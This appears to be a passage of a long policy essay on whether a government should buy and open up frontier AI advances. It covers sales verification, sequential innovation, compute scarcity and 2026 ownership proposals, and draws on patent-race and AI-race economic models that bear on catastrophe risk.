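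The seller can also falsify the price. In Galasso and colleagues' drug-company version of the model, officials can count the units sold, but the inventor may advertise a high price and secretly refund part of it. They mention a lawsuit in which Wisconsin accused several drug manufacturers of misreporting wholesale prices to raise what the state's Medicaid programme paid them. The companies settled for $4.2 million.

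The remedy uses two sets of figures. The government observes sales under exclusive ownership for a while, then buys the patent and observes how much people use the product at the competitive price. An inventor who uses secret refunds to support a false price has to keep it up throughout the first period. If the refunds cost the inventor more than the money refunded, such as interest on loans to finance them, a long enough wait makes the deception unprofitable. Under those conditions, a well-designed buyout always does better than a patent. If the government can vary the price again after the purchase, it can catch a seller whose earlier figures do not match and refuse to pay.

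Fast-growing demand can defeat this approach. A government needs several observations to estimate a demand curve, and in a growing market the curve may shift before the government has collected them. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue approached $47 billion in May 2026, about 47 times its level in early 2025. Few drugs' sales have grown nearly as fast. An official who raised a model's price in March and saw more customers in April would learn very little about what those customers were willing to pay.

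### What AI sales records could show

Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it has to publish regular accounts, but these give revenue for the whole company, not for each model. Its billing records show which customer used which model, how much and at what price. Officials could partly check them against the records of the cloud marketplaces that sell Anthropic's models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run those marketplaces, also compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have invested in it, so they are not entirely neutral sources.

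A laboratory that expected a government to buy its model could inflate the figures in several ways.

- It could charge the full list price and return the difference as credits for other services. Chari and his co-authors see the same weakness in the advance market commitment for vaccines, where a drug company could offer a country cheap antibiotics in return for a larger vaccine order.
- It could invest in start-ups that spend the money on its model.
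- It could move customers from an older model to the new one automatically, so that existing sales appeared to be the result of the advance.
- It could make the model wordier. Laboratories usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word, so answers twice as long would double the measured output without being any more useful.

Officials could count only money that customers had paid and not received back in another form, and exclude sales to companies in which the laboratory had a stake. They could measure completed tasks instead of tokens, though this would require defining a task. Comparing total revenue before and after the launch would help reveal customers who had only switched models. To work out what the lead was worth, officials would also need to know what the laboratory would have earned without it.

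After an open release of an AI advance, use on private machines would go unrecorded. The government would therefore see only part of the competitive outcome that Galasso and colleagues rely on to expose false prices, and it would have to run a longer trial period or accept a rougher estimate.

### Advances that build on one another

Each lead in the example stood alone, but a new training method usually improves on earlier ones. Suppose laboratory A has a method that is worth $10 billion to society by itself. Laboratory B later adds an improvement that raises the total to $25 billion but is useless without A's method. A can argue that all $25 billion depends on its work, and B can claim the $15 billion it added, so their claims add up to $40 billion, more than the total value. Kremer proposes that the government buy complementary patents together, but it cannot do that here because B's improvement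 does not exist when A wants to sell.

If the government pays A only for the $10 billion in value that A created itself, research that mainly helps later inventors will look less worthwhile than it is. If it also pays A for B's improvement, it has to guess how valuable later work will be.

*Rewarding Sequential Innovators* (Hopenhayn, Llobet and Mitchell, 2006) proposes that inventors settle the buyout price among themselves under rules the government sets in advance. Each inventor pays a fee for exclusive rights, and a larger fee sets a higher ceiling price. The next inventor with an improvement must buy out the rights at that price, then pay a fee to set their own ceiling.

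For example, A might choose between paying $1 billion for a ceiling of $10 billion and paying $3 billion for a ceiling of $20 billion. B has an improvement that would earn it $15 billion. Under the lower ceiling, B pays A $10 billion and has $5 billion left for its research costs and its own fee. Under the higher ceiling, B would owe A $20 billion, so it does not go ahead. The scheme charges A for stronger protection because that protection harms B. A laboratory with a weak idea would not expect to recover the extra $2 billion, so the government can also infer something from the choice of fee about the idea's quality, which officials could not observe.

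Taxpayers would pay nothing under this scheme, but the rights would remain exclusive as they passed from one laboratory to the next. To open an advance to everyone, the government could buy the rights at the ceiling price. The laboratory would have chosen that price, at some cost to itself, before it knew who the buyer would be. If laboratories expected the government to buy often, though, they would set higher ceilings, and the fees would have to rise to discourage this.

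Secrecy is the larger obstacle, because the scheme assumes that B cannot use A's idea without buying the rights, and a trade secret does not guarantee that. A laboratory has no reason to pay $3 billion for a ceiling price that its rivals can avoid paying.

Rewarding laboratories with exclusive rights may also drive out competition. Hopenhayn and Mitchell (2011), in *Rewarding Duopoly Innovators*, model two firms whose products compete and whose innovations build on each other. The government cannot observe the quality of an innovation, so it rewards firms with rights to sell the resulting products, and any right it promises to one firm reduces what it can offer the other. In their model, the arrangement that produces the best innovations eventually promises nearly all of these rights to one firm. Cash avoids this problem because the government can pay both firms, but the government must then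 know what each innovation is worth.

### Rivals as bidders

If the government used an auction to estimate an advance's private value, the few companies able to bid would be the seller's rivals, and their bids would partly reflect the benefit of weakening a competitor.

Suppose the model is worth $15 billion to its present owner. A rival that bought it would leave the seller with only its older models, and might then raise the prices of its own other products and earn another $6 billion. The rival could therefore bid up to $21 billion. A government that paid twice this bid would spend $42 billion instead of $30 billion, although the extra $6 billion in the bid would come from higher prices for customers rather than from the model's capabilities. The government could exclude the seller's closest rivals, but that would leave hardly any bidders.

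Rivals know how soon they will catch up, which officials need to find out. A laboratory that expected to match the model within two months would value exclusive use of it at only about $3.3 billion, so a low bid might be the first sign that the lead was nearly over. But the government would release most of what it bought, so a company might also bid less than it thought the model was worth because it expected to get it for free.

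### Scarce computing power

Release lowers a model's price only if other companies have spare chips to run it on. Suppose there are only enough chips to serve 40,000 users of the model that checks engineering drawings, and before the release the laboratory serves all 40,000 at $60 each. After the release, any host can offer the model, but together they can still serve only 40,000 users, so the price stays at $60. The $1.6 million profit that used to go to the laboratory now goes to the owners of the chips. The government has paid at least $1.6 million without making customers better off.

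The price would fall as companies built more data centres, but construction can take years, and the lead in the main example lasts nine months. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, complaining of "endless GPU queues", or long waits for AI chips. Sherman has a commercial interest in this claim, because his company benefits from demand for computing power outside the large providers. If he is right, the government would do better to spend on chips first.

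By contrast, buying a training or software method that makes models cheaper to run could benefit customers without any new chips. If the method let the same chips do twice as much work, hosts could serve 80,000 customers, the price would fall to $20, and customers would gain $2.4 million. When chips are scarce, a government with a limited budget should therefore prefer such methods to a more capable model that needs as much computing power or more.

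Scarcity also reduces what the seller loses. Even after giving the model away, a laboratory with its own chips could keep charging $60 to the customers it had the capacity to serve. It would lose much less than $1.6 million, so a payment based on its earlier profits would be too high.

### Subtracting the harm from release

Some AI models could become more dangerous if their weights were released, whereas a medicine that has passed its trials rarely becomes more dangerous when another company makes it. Criminals might use open weights to plan attacks when the laboratory's own service would have blocked their requests. How much harm release would add is disputed, but the government has to subtract any estimate of it from the model's social value before deciding what to pay. It should subtract only the additional harm, because people also misuse models that stay closed.

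In the main example, the advance is worth $30 billion to society if everyone can use it. Suppose open release adds a 2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the released model is worth only $10 billion to society. The laboratory would refuse an offer of $10 billion because the model's private value is $15 billion. A government that ignored the harm and paid $30 billion would be paying three times what the release was worth.

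The government should not release this model even if the laboratory gave it away, because release would recover a deadweight loss of $7.5 billion but cause an expected $20 billion of harm. The gain would equal the harm if release added a 0.75 percent chance of disaster. Benefits to other researchers would raise that threshold somewhat. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the decision could depend more on this guess than on the sales records.

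The laboratory knows its model best but would earn more if the model seemed safe, so it has a reason to search less thoroughly for dangers before a sale. Holding back part of the payment for a few years would help if any harm became visible in that time and investigators could trace it to the model. But open weights cannot be recalled, so withholding the money would not undo the harm.

### The sums under discussion in 2026

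The 2026 proposals from politicians and companies involve much larger sums than the $30 billion purchase, but they concern shares in companies rather than the right to use an advance.

| Proposal | What the public would get | What the public would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion | Nothing |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50 percent of the largest AI companies, worth nearly $7 trillion by his estimate | Nothing |
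| Nationalisation after a market failure | OpenAI and Anthropic | No figure given |
| The hypothetical buyout | One advance, open to everyone | $30 billion |

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation dates from earlier in the year. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Axios described the talks as very preliminary and reported that OpenAI wanted other laboratories to hand over similar stakes, perhaps through accounts that would give American households a share of the gains. A deal would probably require an act of Congress. The government already owns 9.9 percent of the chip company Intel. It acquired that stake in August 2025 under an existing law, and Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by the time of the Axios report.

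Several investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt. A more serious objection is that a shareholding would give the government a financial interest in its own regulatory decisions. If it restricted an OpenAI model, its shares would probably lose value. Sherman also thought a stake would hurt competition by giving one company a government "stamp of approval". Taking a stake in every laboratory would address his objection but worsen the government's conflict of interest.

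On 2 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far larger transfer, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, reports that an independent commission would oversee the resulting fund. The money would go to direct payments to Americans and to public programmes such as health care and, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), housing. Lichtenberg reports that the shares would carry voting rights and board seats.

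For a fund holding half of the companies to be worth nearly $7 trillion, the companies must be worth almost $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, were together worth about $5.4 trillion at their latest valuations, and half of that is $2.7 trillion. Sanders's estimate must therefore include some of the large established technology companies.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government major control over AI companies and an incentive to make sure they never fail. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion". Trump himself said within hours that the government might take stakes in AI companies. Lichtenberg objects that several of these companies lose billions of dollars a year. Taxpayers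 would not lose a purchase price on a free stake, but owning it could lead them to pay for a rescue.

The tax might do less damage to research than its size suggests. A state that owned half of a laboratory would bear half the cost of each new model and receive half the profit, so projects that were worthwhile before the tax would remain so. The danger is that investors in new companies would expect the one-time tax to be repeated. With half the votes, the public's representatives might be able to press laboratories to release their advances, though this would reduce the fund's dividends.

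The security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security that the United States should wait, and turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors abandon them. The research would go to a body like the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. They oppose large payouts to executives and investors, and would bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay.

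Schneier and his co-author argue that a laboratory can have high social value and almost no private value, because competition between similar models passes most of the benefit to customers. That is possible, but public ownership would then remove little monopoly pricing, and the case for it would rest on keeping useful research and services going. Lower pay would also endanger what the government was buying, since much of a laboratory's value lies in what its staff know. Schneier and his co-author accept that unhappy employees would leave. By December 2026 investors had not abandoned either company. Buying every share in Anthropic at its market price would have cost as much as 55 years of the $40 billion programme in the example.

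### What a government would owe if it took the advance

The Fifth Amendment's "just compensation" normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, with no markup. For the advance in the example, the laboratory could expect at most $15 billion, and less if it kept earning money from the model after the release.

Sanders calls his transfer a tax, and the Constitution does not normally require compensation for taxes. Companies would probably argue in court that a levy of half their shares is a seizure of property that requires compensation. If they won, the government would owe them trillions of dollars.

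A court valuing a listed company could start from its share price, but it would have to choose a date. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November and nearly $2.2 trillion two weeks later, a difference of about $700 billion. A single model has no share price, so each side would present its own forecast of how long the model's lead would have lasted. If that lead were worth $20 billion a year, each extra month would add about $1.7 billion to the valuation.

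The government's other decisions also affect that forecast. When Axios reported on OpenAI's offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. If officials held a model back for three months of a nine-month lead, they would reduce its private value from $15 billion to $10 billion before making any offer. Courts generally disregard a loss of value that the taking itself causes, but a laboratory would find it hard to prove that a delay for safety testing was meant to lower the price.

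## Whether public purchase would slow the race

A laboratory that expects to sell its next advance to the government still has to make that advance before its rivals do. Whether public purchase would slow the race therefore depends on how much more the government would pay the winner than it would pay the others.

### The gap between winning and losing

Economists have studied this question with models of patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and the first to succeed gets the patent. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, calculates how hard n identical firms work if the first to succeed earns W and each of the others earns F by imitating the invention. A larger W makes firms work faster, and a larger F makes them work more slowly. When the date at which they would abandon the project is far away, their effort at any moment is proportional to

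(W − F) × (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

Suppose exclusive ownership of an AI advance would earn the winner $15 billion and each follower $3 billion, a gap of $12 billion. If the government pays the winner $15 billion and keeps the advance closed, the gap and the effort to win both stay the same. If the government releases the advance and this raises each follower's earnings to $5 billion, the gap shrinks to $10 billion and effort falls by a sixth. But if it also applies Kremer's markup of 2 and pays the winner $30 billion, the gap grows to $25 billion and effort more than doubles.

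Firms make the least effort when each earns the same amount no matter which one succeeds first. Even then they make some effort, because a firm that only waits takes the risk that no rival will ever succeed.

In most industries, faster research is a reason to offer a larger prize, since a new drug, for example, reaches patients sooner. But AI laboratories might cause a disaster by hurrying, a risk that Reinganum's model does not include.

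Publishing an advance can also change how many laboratories compete. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes races in which past research gives a firm a lasting lead, and a firm that falls behind stops competing unless it can jump ahead. If a government buys the leader's work and publishes it, the followers can catch up, and laboratories that had given up might start competing for the next advance.

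### When a laboratory would accept a month's delay

Gan also includes the risk that a catastrophe at any laboratory, such as losing control of an AI system, eliminates what all of them stand to earn. The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Delay can lower the total hazard because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

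Five quantities determine how much delay a laboratory will accept.

- N is the number of laboratories, three in the main scenario.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month, which is what a laboratory loses by receiving its money a month later.
- Π is the commercial prize for the laboratory that ends up leading the market. B is what each laboratory is worth at the end even if it does not win. In the main scenario Π is three times B.
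- π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to earn, Π / (Π + NB), or one half.
- κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how strongly the chance of winning depends on arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. At κ = 0.075, a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize.

Suppose three laboratories are level and one of them finishes a month later than it could have. The wait reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. It also reduces its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth 3B and the laboratory's whole expected payoff is 2B, this lower chance reduces the payoff by another 2.5 percent. The total loss is r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75 percent.

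Now let V be the amount by which a month's delay lowers the hazard on a laboratory's development path. Each laboratory accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so when one of them waits alone, everyone's hazard falls by only V/N. The laboratory accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the cost. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's racing condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In the main scenario the right-hand side, which Gan calls the hurdle, is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month. If the three laboratories jointly chose one pace to maximise their combined payoff, they would take the whole hazard into account, and none would gain on the others by hurrying. They would then accept any delay that cut the hazard by at least r, or 0.25 percent, which is 1/33 of the hurdle when they race.

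A month's delay is worth most when laboratories are moving fast, so they slow down until the value of another month's delay falls below the threshold for waiting. Lowering that threshold therefore slows the race.

### Payment designs

Gan varies the size of the prize and the rules of the contest but does not model buyouts. The second column of the table applies Gan's results to public purchase. "Research" is the share of a laboratory's computing power used to make its models more capable. It cannot exceed 95 percent because safety research always takes 5 percent.

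| Case in Gan's model | Closest payment design | Hurdle, percent a month | Research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize three times as large | Pay the first, with a large markup | 12 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Main scenario | Pay the first what leading would have earned | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize a third as large | Buy and release after a delay | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
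| Prize does not depend on speed | Pay all who qualify | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Immediate sharing of all findings | Pay for early publication | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The smallest research shares are hard to take literally, so the order of the cases matters more than the exact figures. The laboratories in Gan's model lose no revenue by neglecting their products, and their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount.

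Paying the first laboratory to arrive does not slow the race if the payment matches the commercial prize it replaces. With a markup of 2, π rises to two-thirds and the hurdle to 10.75 percent, which would be enough to push research to its 95 percent limit. A contract can also be more sensitive to dates than the market, because customers can switch to a better model that arrives later, while a government that promises to pay only the first laboratory cannot. If κ doubles and the prize stays the same, research again reaches 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81 percent.

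Paying every laboratory that meets a standard removes the reward for speed if the payment replaces the commercial prize. This need not cost more in total, since three payments of B equal one prize of 3B. But if each laboratory receives B and still competes for the commercial prize, π falls only to one third and the hurdle to 5.75 percent. In Gan's scenario, that means a research share between 11 and 25 percent and a chance of catastrophe between 53 and 66 percent. The payment still helps a little because it gives each laboratory more to lose. An early deadline, or a fund that early suppliers can exhaust, would reward speed again.

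The payment rules matter even more when the government pays for early publication. If every laboratory publishes its findings at once, none can get ahead, and the hazard each one adds affects the path they all share. Each laboratory then weighs the full hazard only against discounting, as it would if they all decided jointly. But a bounty for whoever publishes a finding first would create a new contest, and so would the rule Zanolini and Le recommend for open contests, which pays for each improvement. That rule is meant to encourage progress, so it suits a sponsor who wants more speed. To slow the race, the government would have to pay laboratories for taking part and sharing everything, regardless of how much each one found.

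In the model, laboratories would gain from such an arrangement even without payment. If they race, they have a 25 percent chance of surviving to collect anything, and after discounting for the 18-month wait, their expected payoff is about 24 percent of the final stake. If they share everything, their chance of surviving rises to 94 percent, and their expected payoff is about 79 percent of the stake, even after a 69-month wait. They do not share everything voluntarily because each would gain by keeping a finding to itself while the others shared. Government payments would therefore be most useful if a laboratory lost them when inspectors caught it hiding research.

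Buying an advance and releasing it after a delay has an effect somewhere in between. In the earlier example, the model earns its owner $20 billion a year more than its rivals' models for nine months, or $15 billion in all. If the government releases it after three months, the owner earns only $5 billion extra from exclusive sales, a third as much. But if the government pays the winner the other $10 billion, the reward for arriving first is again $15 billion and the race continues as before.

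The government could instead divide the $10 billion equally among the three laboratories. Before the winner was known, each would then expect the same $5 billion as under exclusive ownership. Evenly matched laboratories might accept, but one that was already ahead would not, so they would have to sign before a leader emerged. Even then, a head start would still have some value because of the three months of exclusive sales.

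### One advance or the whole contest

The prize in Gan's model is leadership of the market at the end of the race, which could be worth far more than the lead from a single AI model. Suppose leadership is worth $1.5 trillion and each of the three laboratories is worth $500 billion without it. If the government removes the reward for one $15 billion lead, the prize shrinks by 1 percent and the hurdle falls from 8.25 to about 8.21 percent, so the race would hardly change.

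For public purchase to slow the race more, the government would have to commit beforehand to opening every important advance, including the last one. A laboratory that expected the last advance to make it the market leader would refuse an ordinary offer, much as the owners of the most profitable inventions refuse the optional reward in Shavell and van Ypersele's model. The government would therefore need either a contract signed early or the power to compel a sale. If laboratories doubted that later governments would honor the commitment, they would keep racing for the advance they hoped to own.

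The seller can also spend the payment on more chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work), but their effect on danger depends on how many firms compete. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can do more safety work while also speeding up research. A buyout contract could require the seller to spend part of the money on safety, though the seller might then use its own funds for speed.

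More competitors would work against a slowdown. In Gan's scenario, two laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three laboratories the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 and 81 percent. Releasing an advance could therefore undo much of what a smaller prize had achieved if it brought one more laboratory back into the contest. These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not by itself add to the industry's hazard. If it does, the share of computing power spent on research may fall as laboratories join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

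### Where the result weakens or fails

Gan's figures describe a scenario, and nobody has measured κ. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that would produce that split. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25 percent hurdle, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if laboratories behave this way, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

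The effect of changing the prize also depends on the size of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle that fits the same research share is only 1.7 percent a month. A prize that did not depend on speed would then reduce research to 5.2 percent and the chance of catastrophe to about 10 percent. A common pace would reduce it to 3.8 percent. Changing the prize still helps, but the contest now accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap between racing and a common pace, down from 65 percent. The larger part comes from each laboratory ignoring the harm it does to the others, and a payment that only stops rewarding speed does not correct that.

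The explanation holds only if the risk at full speed is above about 11.8 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, a month's delay at the assumed speed cuts the hazard by only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that remains when speed earns no prize. Laboratories would then put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, for which Gan expects the risk to be higher. If the risk is below 11.8 percent even at full speed, this model gives little support for using payments to slow the race.

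The same fit fails when the race takes less than about 13 months. A short race concentrates the danger in fewer months, so delay exposes everyone to more of it. If κ stays at its original value, laboratories in a 12-month race go to the 95 percent limit. Delay is also useless if laboratories learn nothing from safety research, because it then only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems. Even laboratories acting together would not choose to slow down in that case.

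Private research is a more practical problem, because a laboratory could sell its finished model and publish the method while keeping a better method it was already testing. Laboratories would then compete on the work the government had not bought, and auditors would struggle to find ideas that engineers had not yet written down.

If American laboratories published everything and a foreign competitor published nothing, the competitor could combine their discoveries with its own and would usually be ahead. The American laboratories would again have a reason to hurry and keep secrets. Gan leaves this possibility out of the model. Foreign readers can see anything released openly, so a scheme that pays for publication needs either foreign participation or limits on access, and those limits would make the scheme less open.

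### Motives other than money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between rivals who may care about more than their own profits. Teams gain speed by skimping on safety. A team gets 1 if it builds the AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

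When no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n),

where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. (If μ is larger than e × n, the chance is zero.) With three teams and μ = 1, the chance is 67 percent at an enmity of 1, 33 percent at 0.5 and zero at one third or below.

If teams cared only about money, a government could set their level of enmity, e, by deciding how to divide the payments. Paying losers half as much as the winner would set e at 0.5. But researchers may also want credit for a discovery, executives may distrust a rival's values, and a government may see another country's success as a threat. If these motives would keep e at 0.5 even with equal pay, no division of the money can bring the chance of disaster below 33 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building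 trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Buying a discovery and releasing it would share it, but may not build much trust if the sale was compulsory.

In their model, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities. With three teams, full enmity and μ = 1, it rises from 67 to 75 percent whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that finds a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. A government that tested several laboratories' models to decide whom to pay, and then published the scores, might increase the danger in this way.

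### Races in which firms respond to each other

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team chooses its safety level once. Information can have the opposite effect when firms can watch one another and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk disaster only if the more advanced one goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

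In the simplest version, the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, and two thresholds determine what happens. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, β the rate at which its rival's development reduces that profit, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is below

(1 − g)(α − β),

firms that are level at the edge of the safe zone do not keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing no longer makes sense for them. In between, both racing and a safe pace can sustain themselves, because each firm does what it expects of the other.

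As an invented example, let α be 30 percent a year, β 25 percent and g one half. The thresholds are then 2.5 and 15 percent a year, so firms facing a hazard of 3 percent can keep to a safe pace. If the government offers a markup for more capable models and this raises α to 33 percent, the lower threshold rises to 4 percent. That is above the hazard, so the firms can no longer keep to the safe pace. On this reasoning, a badly designed purchase scheme could start a race between firms that had been holding back.

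Secrecy can also undermine the safe pace. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, a rival learns too late that the firm has sped up. With the original figures and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the safe pace lasts only if the rival finds out within about six months. At a hazard of 5 percent, the delay can be up to about two and a half years, because the firms have more to fear from a race. A purchase contract that let inspectors follow a laboratory's unreleased models and report any acceleration to its rivals could therefore help even if the government never bought anything.

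*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, provides a separate check on Gan's result about the prize. It models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, there is an upper limit to how far they will go, and this limit rises as profits depend more on being ahead. In one example, the limit is 1.0 (in units of development time) if the firms split the market evenly regardless of their technology, 3.5 if each firm's share depends moderately on its lead, and 4.7 if it depends twice as strongly. The direction of the effect matches Gan's result, but these are only upper limits, and the firms may stop earlier.

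Their second model also shows why a promise to slow down may fail. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, if each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If they also distrust each other enough, they always do. Faster news does not help at every stage, because a firm may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

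Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A smaller prize would not necessarily make such firms leave, but a larger one could attract new entrants. The researchers also find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances. If a government already plans to spend billions of dollars on AI advances, it could consider funding such a project instead of paying the laboratories that move fastest.

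### A binding limit on speed

A government could also legally limit the share of its computing power that each laboratory devotes to capability research. In Gan's main scenario, the limit that is best for the laboratories jointly is 0.06 percent, the same share they would choose with full sharing, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the limit may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, close to the 49 percent from cutting the prize by two-thirds. A moderate limit could therefore do about as much good as a large cut in the reward.

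The limit has to cover every laboratory. If the government paid one laboratory to slow to 0.06 percent and left its two rivals alone, the rivals would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common limit. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that rivals would follow a firm that credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what laboratories keep if they lose.

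Safety requirements alone reduce risk less than a speed limit does. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if racing laboratories had to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety, they would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. By the same calculation, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the laboratories devoted the same share to safety but also kept to a common pace. A purchase contract that required more safety work but still paid the first laboratory to achieve an advance would have the same weakness.

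A speed limit costs the government much less than replacing a commercial prize, but it has to be enforced against laboratories that would profit from breaking it. At the common pace, another month's delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25 percent, while a laboratory competing for the full prize would demand a cut of 8.25 percent before accepting that delay. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of a government-led slowdown warn it could protect the profits of established firms. Opening advances to everyone would answer part of that criticism, though it could also bring more laboratories into the race.

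Payments could make a limit easier to enforce. If they removed the reward for arriving early, a laboratory would demand only 0.75 percent to delay another month, so it would have much less to gain from cheating. The government could also withhold money from a laboratory that exceeded the limit. But the government would still have to know how each laboratory used its chips, and paying the first laboratory to arrive would make cheating more profitable.

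## Whether public purchase would spread control or move it to the state

A government that buys an AI advance can release it to everyone, license it on equal terms or keep it in public custody. All three choices end the laboratory's exclusive ownership, but they differ in who controls the advance afterward.

| | Release to everyone | Licensing on equal terms | Public custody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
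| Who can use it | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone who accepts the published terms | The government and users it approves |
| Who can improve it | Anyone, without permission | Licensees, if the terms allow changes | Government staff and contractors |
| Who can refuse access | Nobody, though hosting companies can turn customers away | The licensing office, on grounds stated in the terms | The government |

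Equal licensing is riskier for model weights than for patents, because a thief can copy the weights. Suppose each licensee has an independent 1 percent chance a year of having the weights stolen. With 5 licensees, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5 percent, and with 50 it is about 40 percent. The government could instead license a few hosting companies and require them to serve every customer at the same price, but those companies would hold some of the power that the laboratory had.

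### What happened when patents opened

In January 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents for free. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched 4,533 of them with about 70,000 patents of the same age, in the same field and with the same number of earlier citations. New patents have to cite the ones they build on, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on innovation.

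The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Over the first five years of free licensing, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, and large, old companies by only about 6 percent. Bell's licences had not been very expensive, with royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's price, so small firms may have gained more from no longer having to negotiate with Bell than from saving the royalties.

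None of the increase came from telecommunications, although 42 percent of the patents mainly concerned telephones and telegraphs. Bell's operating companies controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. They bought their equipment from Bell's manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could therefore use Bell's inventions for free but had almost no one to sell to. Bell did not control the customers in other industries, and the settlement barred it from entering those industries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, later credited the lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

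A start-up that improved a released AI model could face a milder version of the same barrier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have not shut competitors out of their cloud marketplaces as Bell did, but a government that opened an AI advance to everyone without monitoring those marketplaces could repeat the mistake made with Bell in 1956.

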